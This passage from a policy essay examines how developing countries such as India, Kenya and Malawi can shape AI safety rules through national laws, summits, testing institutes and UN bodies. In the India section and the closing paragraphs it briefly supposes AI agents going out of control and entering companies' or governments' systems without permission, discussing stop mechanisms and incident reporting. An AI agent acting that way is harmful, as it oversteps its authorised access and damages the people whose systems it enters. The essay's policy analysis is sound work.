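South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users. Large foreign providers, including any with a million daily users in the country, must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. No large developer would change a model to avoid a fine that small. The representative requirement is more useful because it gives Korean officials someone who has to answer their questions. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, also requires foreign suppliers of high-risk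 systems to have a contact in the country.

A bill before Nigeria's lawmakers in early 2026 would let a regulator demand information from AI companies and block unsafe systems. It would allow fines of up to ten million naira (about $7,000) or 2% of a company's revenue in Nigeria, which would be $100,000 for a developer that earned $5 million there. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion. Nigeria could copy the EU's formula, but it would struggle to collect more than the company's assets in Nigeria.

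Older laws can work too. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 follows the EU's data law closely. In 2025 the High Court in Nairobi relied on it to order the deletion of biometric data that the iris-scanning project Worldcoin had collected from Kenyans. Sam Altman co-founded the company behind Worldcoin. The case concerned data collection, not a frontier model, but it shows that an African court can apply a borrowed law to a foreign technology company.

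#### When EU rules protect people elsewhere

Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because making a separate European version would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The effect depends on how easily a company can vary its product by country. A company can block a request in Germany and allow it in India, as Grok's restrictions showed, but training a separate model for each country is much harder. If the EU makes a developer test whether a model can help people make biological weapons and fix any problems it finds, Indians will probably get the safer model too.

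The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Indians could benefit from the assessments even if their own government did nothing. They would benefit less from the reports, which go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities in Europe. European officials also have little reason to demand tests in Telugu. Indians have no vote on whether Europe keeps its rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses.

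Countries can copy the EU's law, but they need people to apply it. The EU's AI Office has more than 100 staff. A ministry with three staff could accept the safety documents that a developer has already prepared for Europe and spend its time on local problems, such as whether the model gives safe medical advice in Hausa.

### Would the companies leave?

Governments often fear that a company will withdraw its product or launch it late, and both have happened. In July 2024, Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil after the data protection authority stopped it from training on Brazilians' posts. The authority lifted its order at the end of August, once Meta had presented a plan to comply, and Meta's chatbot launched in Brazil in October. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, then restored it with better privacy information and an age check. Google launched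 its Bard chatbot in the EU and Brazil about four months later than in the United States and Britain.

Users went without access for weeks or months during these delays, but in each case the company came back or eventually arrived. Grok also returned to Indonesia. But all of these are large or rich markets, so we can't tell from them what a developer would do in a small one.

Suppose a country's rules cost a developer $2 million a year. That is one cent per user in a country with 200 million users, roughly the number ChatGPT has in India, but $10 per user in a country with 200,000. Most of those users pay nothing, so the developer might well leave the smaller country. Rules that reuse another country's paperwork would cost far less, and a duty to send a warning after an incident would cost almost nothing until an incident occurred.

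Licensing every new model before its release would be riskier. In March 2024, MeitY told companies to get permission before offering under-tested models to Indians, then dropped the requirement within two weeks after start-ups objected. The requirement could have delayed Indian developers such as Sarvam as well as OpenAI.

India may have more to fear from the US government than from the companies. It has already dropped its online advertising levy while trying to ease trade tensions with the US, and the Trump administration could treat a strict AI law as another trade barrier. It would be hard to make that objection to a reporting duty that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly welcomed.

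### The law India has yet to draft

On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its most important subject. The paper would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills. Before this announcement, the government had argued that existing laws and voluntary norms were enough, as Hindustan Times noted. Vaishnaw still wanted industry to take "primary responsibility" for the risks.

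The ministry prefers to leave detailed rules to regulators such as the RBI. One official said that strict rules from MeitY would affect every industry, including those with little at stake. In late November, officials told NDTV (*AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*) that the government was working on a liability framework and testing standards but wanted to avoid an entirely new regulatory system. An AI safety institute was "being considered", although in July the government had described one as being established.

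NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that India needs a robust AI law soon and that rules for online platforms can't be a permanent substitute, because regulation has to cover anyone who uses AI. Kazim Rizvi, head of the think tank The Dialogue, thinks India is right to take its time while regulators such as SEBI, the securities regulator, respond to the risks they see. Rizvi's approach works where a sector has a capable regulator, but neither the central bank (RBI) nor the telecom regulator (TRAI) is responsible for responding if an AI developer's agent enters a small furniture exporter's cloud account.

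The paper missed its November deadline. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that it was nearly ready, but that officials were revising it again to cover advanced models and new concerns about encryption and had given no release date. The steps remaining in late November were consultation among ministries, then public consultation, then drafting a law.

An official told the newspaper that India can't have a law that stays fixed while AI develops. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of the statute, but it does little to justify delaying the paper, since AI will still be developing in 2027. India already updates its IT rules without a new act of Parliament, as it did for deepfakes in February.

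Vaishnaw has also said that people must be able to stop AI agents that go out of control. According to Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an AI specialist who spoke to NDTV, such a rule would have to specify that an operator can block the agent's next actions, withdraw its access and cancel its pending jobs. The operator would also need records and recovery procedures, because stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done.

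Some of this doesn't have to wait for the consultation. Section 70B of the IT Act lets CERT-In issue directions to companies and "any other person" on cyber incidents. CERT-In used that power in 2022 to impose its six-hour reporting rule. It could also direct every AI developer that serves Indian users to report when one of its agents enters an Indian system without permission, and to keep the records investigators would need.

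## Does a seat in international bodies change the rules?

On its own, Malawi has little hope of making OpenAI report an intrusion, so it would depend on rules that many governments write together. Malawi had no part in the best-known ones. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven of the UN's 193 members were in all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, were in none.

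### What the figure of 118 measures

The seven initiatives in the sample were the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the G20, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and texts from the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. This choice explains part of the result, because only G7 members could join the G7's statement, so no other country could have been in all seven. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), by Chesterman, the advisory body's principal researcher, notes that the seven countries were the G7. India was in four of the initiatives and Kenya in two.

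The count also leaves out the UN's own work, including a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, its cultural agency, and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) repeated the figure a year later as if it were current, and went further than the UN by describing the 118 countries as outside any significant international effort.

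The Council of Europe's treaty is the only one of the seven initiatives that can legally bind a government. Malawi lost no legal rights by being absent from the other six, but its absence left other governments to decide which risks to discuss.

The figure of 118 countries is now out of date. According to the published list of signatories, 28 of them, including Bhutan, Ethiopia, Fiji and Tanzania, endorsed a comparable text, the New Delhi Declaration, in February 2026. That would leave 90 that have joined no such text, including Ghana and Malawi.

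### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no permanent staff or budget of their own, and they cannot bind anyone. The host pays for the meeting, invites the guests and largely sets the agenda, so hosting gives a country much more influence than signing does. The table draws on Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection, and on Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*.

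| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | References to safety | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including India, Kenya, China and the US | 15 | Plans for governments to test new models before release; first AI safety institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without India or China | 14 | Safety commitments from 16 companies; plans for a network of institutes |
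| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US or Britain | 6 | $400 million for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and two organisations, including the US and China | 0 | Two voluntary commitments from companies; several voluntary platforms |

The smallest group got the most specific promises about severe risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung were among the 16 developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The signatories promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and explain how they would stay below it.

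But the Seoul group split nine months later, when the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain complained that the statement did too little about national security, while the United States wanted to talk about opportunities and warned Europe against excessive regulation. Both governments then removed "safety" from the names of their institutes.

Attention to safety had already begun to decline in Paris, so India wasn't solely responsible. But as host, India chose to focus on spreading AI's benefits, which Singh and colleagues describe as a deliberate move away from the debate about frontier risks.

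### What governments signed in New Delhi

Reported totals for the declaration differ because countries kept joining. On 21 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In early March, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) put the total at 89. By 30 April it was at least 92, but Singh and colleagues are inconsistent about whether that number includes the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Kenya is on the published list of 89, but Nigeria and South Africa are not.

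The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven thematic sections.

| Subject | What the governments did |
|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | Took note of a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth | Took note of the Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary platform for copying successful uses of AI |
| Security and trust | Recognised the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry and "appropriate policy frameworks"; recognised a voluntary Trusted AI Commons of tools and benchmarks |
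| Science | Took note of a voluntary network of research institutions |
| Social empowerment | Took note of plans for a voluntary platform to exchange lessons |
| Skills | Took note of voluntary principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Energy and efficiency | Recognised voluntary principles that "would guide" them; took note of a guide to infrastructure |

In diplomatic language, to "take note" of something is to acknowledge it without approving or rejecting it. The nearest thing to a promise is in the preamble, where the governments say they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. They don't pledge any money, set a deadline or appoint anyone to check on progress. The words "safety" and "risk" don't appear in the text.

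Some accounts make the declaration sound stronger than it is. Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) describes a commitment to ensure that AI's benefits are "equitably shared across humanity", but the governments wrote only that they believe AI's promise "is best realized" when humanity shares its benefits. Research ICT Africa's article reports that signatories committed to adopting frameworks for interoperable, sovereign AI, but the text contains no such commitment. The article is more accurate in calling the governance commitments minimal and operationally thin.

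The leaders who came to New Delhi didn't change the declaration's wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated by officials in Brussels on 10 February, matches the final text apart from small corrections of spelling and grammar. Officials labelled the draft "revised", so governments had probably negotiated over an earlier version. But there is no public record of who asked for which changes, so it is impossible to tell whether Kenya or Bhutan changed any of the text.

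The weak wording probably helped persuade the United States to sign. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the summit that his government "totally reject[s] global governance of AI". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the US could still sign because the text described its frameworks as voluntary and non-binding.

Little has visibly followed from the seven sections. By the end of April, 25 countries and organisations had endorsed the charter on spreading AI, barely a quarter of those that had "taken note" of it. India released 170 examples of AI in use in fields such as health and farming, which could help fill the Global AI Impact Commons. There is no public evidence yet that another country has used the platform to copy one of them.

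### What the companies promised

Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket. There are two commitments:

1. **Usage.** Companies will publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They can publish the data themselves or through an international project, according to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*. The deadline is the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.
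2. **Languages.** Companies will strengthen their tests of how well AI works in different languages and cultures, especially under-represented ones. They will work with governments on datasets and benchmarks, but each company can choose its own methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

The commitment on usage is the easier one to check because companies have to publish something by a certain date. OpenAI partly fulfilled it in April with an analysis of how Indians in different cities use ChatGPT. Anthropic had been publishing similar statistics since before the summit, so its promise mostly confirmed existing practice. An official in Bihar planning retraining would also need figures by occupation and district, which the commitment doesn't specify.

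The language commitment addresses a weakness found in the joint test of ten languages, where safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. At the summit, Anthropic announced work on local evaluations with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, according to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026). But OpenAI and Google DeepMind still don't break down their published results on harmful requests by language. Neither company has clearly broken the commitment, because a company can strengthen its tests without publishing the results.

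In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the language commitment a massive step forward and credit it to years of work by researchers and campaigners. They warn that the commitment could become a box-ticking exercise. For example, a translated American health test might leave out the questions Indians ask about tuberculosis. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to accept evaluators they haven't chosen.

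Companies are expected to report their progress through the Hiroshima framework, a questionnaire that the G7 developed and the OECD runs. India belongs to neither body. So even the main commitments from a summit in the Global South depend on a reporting system that richer countries designed.

The commitments don't cover severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, said people at the summit had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors", but none of this appeared in the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful and told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign, if they led to binding agreements.

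### The network of testing institutes

Ten governments and the EU agreed in Seoul to link their AI safety institutes, which test models and develop testing methods. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members included Kenya, the only African country, but not India.

The network can't force a company to hand over a model. Its members share methods, run tests together and agree on how to interpret the results. At the first meeting, governments and charities announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but each member otherwise pays for its own work. That makes membership worth more to Britain, which has a large institute, than to Kenya. Membership also doesn't bring early access to models, and Britain got early access to Mythos Preview through its own relationship with Anthropic.

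A country's language can be included in an international test without the country having a seat. The network's joint test covered ten languages, including Telugu, although India didn't take part. Swahili was also included, probably because Kenya participated. With a seat, India could have supplied more than one native speaker to review the Telugu answers.

India would probably be welcome, but it first has to set up the safety institute that its government is still considering. Meanwhile, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere have formed a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, according to The Asia Group. The network could develop tests that suit poorer countries, though it has even less power than a government institute to get an unreleased model from a company.

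### The UN's panel of 40 scientists

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts from all five UN regions. It reviews existing research and can't order companies to disclose anything, so it may miss evidence that a developer keeps private.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Four months is very fast by UN standards. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. The *Preliminary Report* centrally warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late by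 the time the evidence is clear.

The negotiations over the UN's AI panel are the best-documented test of whether developing countries can change a negotiated text. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 of them, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that didn't explain how the panel would set its rules.

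A lack of seats can't explain why the bloc didn't get what it wanted. Its 134 countries made up more than two thirds of the UN's members, so they could have won a vote. They presumably preferred a text that richer countries would support and help pay for.

It is less clear that they were worse off as a result. A panel that governments supervised might have listened more to Malawi, but it would also have given the United States and China a way to delay or soften its findings. Oweke sees the choice as a trade-off between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Companies may also influence the panel, since four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology firms.

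### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was open to all 193 UN members, and 163 sent delegations, including more than 60 ministers. More than 3,000 people attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

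The Dialogue largely solves the problem that the UN identified in 2024, if measured by attendance. But it can't make binding rules. Its main product is a summary by the two chairs, not a text that governments negotiated and signed. The summary records calls for more computing power, skills and institutions in developing countries, and for those countries to help shape and govern AI as well as gain access to it.

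Aneja and Gupta, who work at an Indian research group, also point to the absence of the United States. They think the discussions rarely identified who was responsible for a harm, and too readily assumed that more access to AI would benefit poor countries. They want the Dialogue to press for mandatory disclosures by companies and enforceable limits. They also want it to give regulators practical tools that a small ministry could use even if the United States never returned, such as standards for buying AI.

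India sent a junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, who said India remained committed to an AI future that is "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive" (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). He used the word "safe" less than five months after the New Delhi Declaration had avoided the word "safety".

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called at the meeting for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In February he had proposed a Global Fund on AI of $3 billion, which is so far only a target. The five American technology giants were on course to invest that much about every day and a half in 2026, but it would be a large sum for the countries with the least computing power.

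### Decisions taken in smaller rooms

Companies and a few governments made the AI decisions that most affected India in 2026. Anthropic chose its first Mythos partners seven weeks after signing the New Delhi commitments, and in June the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. No promise made in New Delhi covered who gets access to a model or who can take it away, so neither decision broke one.

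Chesterman argues that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. Governments still control markets, chips and the companies, but have little incentive to use that control towards a common end. A UN text can influence the companies' decisions only if a company or its home government chooses to follow it.

The United States and China are also talking directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks includes that agreement.

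These talks can reach further than those in Geneva because nearly all frontier developers are in the two countries. A safety rule that both governments enforced would protect people in India and Malawi even if their own governments hadn't signed it. But India would have no say if the two also agreed to keep powerful models from everyone else. The results so far are also as vague as anything agreed in New Delhi, which suggests that a small meeting isn't enough to produce firm rules.

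India has a seat in Pax Silica, a small US-led supply-chain alliance. On 16 November, it and nine other countries signed a declaration under the alliance on critical minerals, chip design and energy networks (Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026)). Membership gives Indian officials a regular place to raise concerns about the reliability of American supplies. Kenya and Malawi aren't members, so they can't raise their own concerns there.

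### Has a developing country changed a text, a test or a budget?

The language commitment is the strongest evidence that a seat can change a text. The companies' promises in Seoul included nothing similar, and the commitment appeared when India hosted the summit and made inclusion one of its themes. Some companies might have moved in this direction anyway, because researchers and campaigners had already worked on the issue and Singapore was already leading tests in many languages. Still, India got American companies to sign the commitment. Its effect on the models is unknown.

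India's influence as host also worked in the other direction. A working group at the New Delhi summit had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tests for countries in the Global South. The declaration instead has a "Trusted AI Commons", which seems to be the same project under a name more governments could accept. People who worry about severe risks can't assume more influence for developing countries will lead to stricter safety rules.

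Kenya's seat probably helped get Swahili included in the tests, though Telugu's inclusion shows that the seat may not have been essential. The network has published no evidence that it changed its methods after hearing from Kenyan reviewers, which would be a better sign of Kenya's influence.

The evidence that a seat influences budgets is the weakest. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a China-sponsored resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with wide support from developing countries. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), the secretary-general later produced a report on voluntary ways to pay for this. The proposal for a $3 billion fund followed. Developing countries have therefore helped put a fund on the agenda but have not yet received the money. The $400 million announced in Paris is real, but nothing suggests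 that a developing country determined its size or use.

These few cases suggest that a seat in an international body sometimes helps. Hosting a summit helped India change what companies promised, and ordinary membership may have helped Kenya get its language tested. Numbers alone didn't help the 134 countries at the UN. India and Kenya each asked for something that was easy to grant and that the powerful side had no strong reason to refuse.

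### Wide forums, narrow forums and who has to act

Critics of wide forums can point out that the meeting in Geneva came 22 months after world leaders agreed, in September 2024, to set up the UN panel and the Dialogue. Any large government can also weaken a text by threatening not to sign. Chesterman adds that when governments discussed AI at the UN in 2024, they did not want an ambitious new institution and had no money for one. In his view, major changes to global institutions usually follow a crisis, as the UN followed the Second World War.

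One argument against narrow forums is that if ten rich countries decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, people elsewhere bear that risk without having agreed to it. For this reason, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for a UN-centred framework in a report of the Chinese-led World Internet Conference. China is also promoting a new World AI Cooperation Organization, so the argument suits its diplomacy. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but a Chinese-led organisation wouldn't necessarily give Malawi more influence than an American-led one.

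Narrow forums can also include too few countries for a rule to work, depending on who has to carry it out. A few companies in two countries train frontier models, so a small group that included the US and China could in principle agree on tests before release. Controls on dangerous biological materials need wider agreement, because an attacker can look for a country that doesn't have them. A system for reporting AI incidents also needs someone in each country to receive the warning. An agreement among ten governments would leave most countries uncovered by measures like these.

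Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports a mixed approach, in which small groups of countries would work out technical standards and the UN would connect these groups and help other countries adopt the standards. Chatham House accepts that this can't bind the United States or China, but thinks other countries could make their own rules more compatible, so that a developer in Nairobi wouldn't have to pay for a new set of safety tests in each market.

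At the Geneva Dialogue, Costa Rica proposed reaching a minimum level of compatibility by 2027. Governments would keep their own laws but agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and ways to test AI in many languages. It is the most practical proposal from a developing country in Geneva, though governments haven't adopted it.

The incident reports would be a good place to start. A common form and a list of national contacts would take few resources and could keep warnings from going unread, as OpenAI's did in Australia. With the list, OpenAI would know whom to tell if one of its agents entered a server in Malawi. Governments could agree on both the form and the list at the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.
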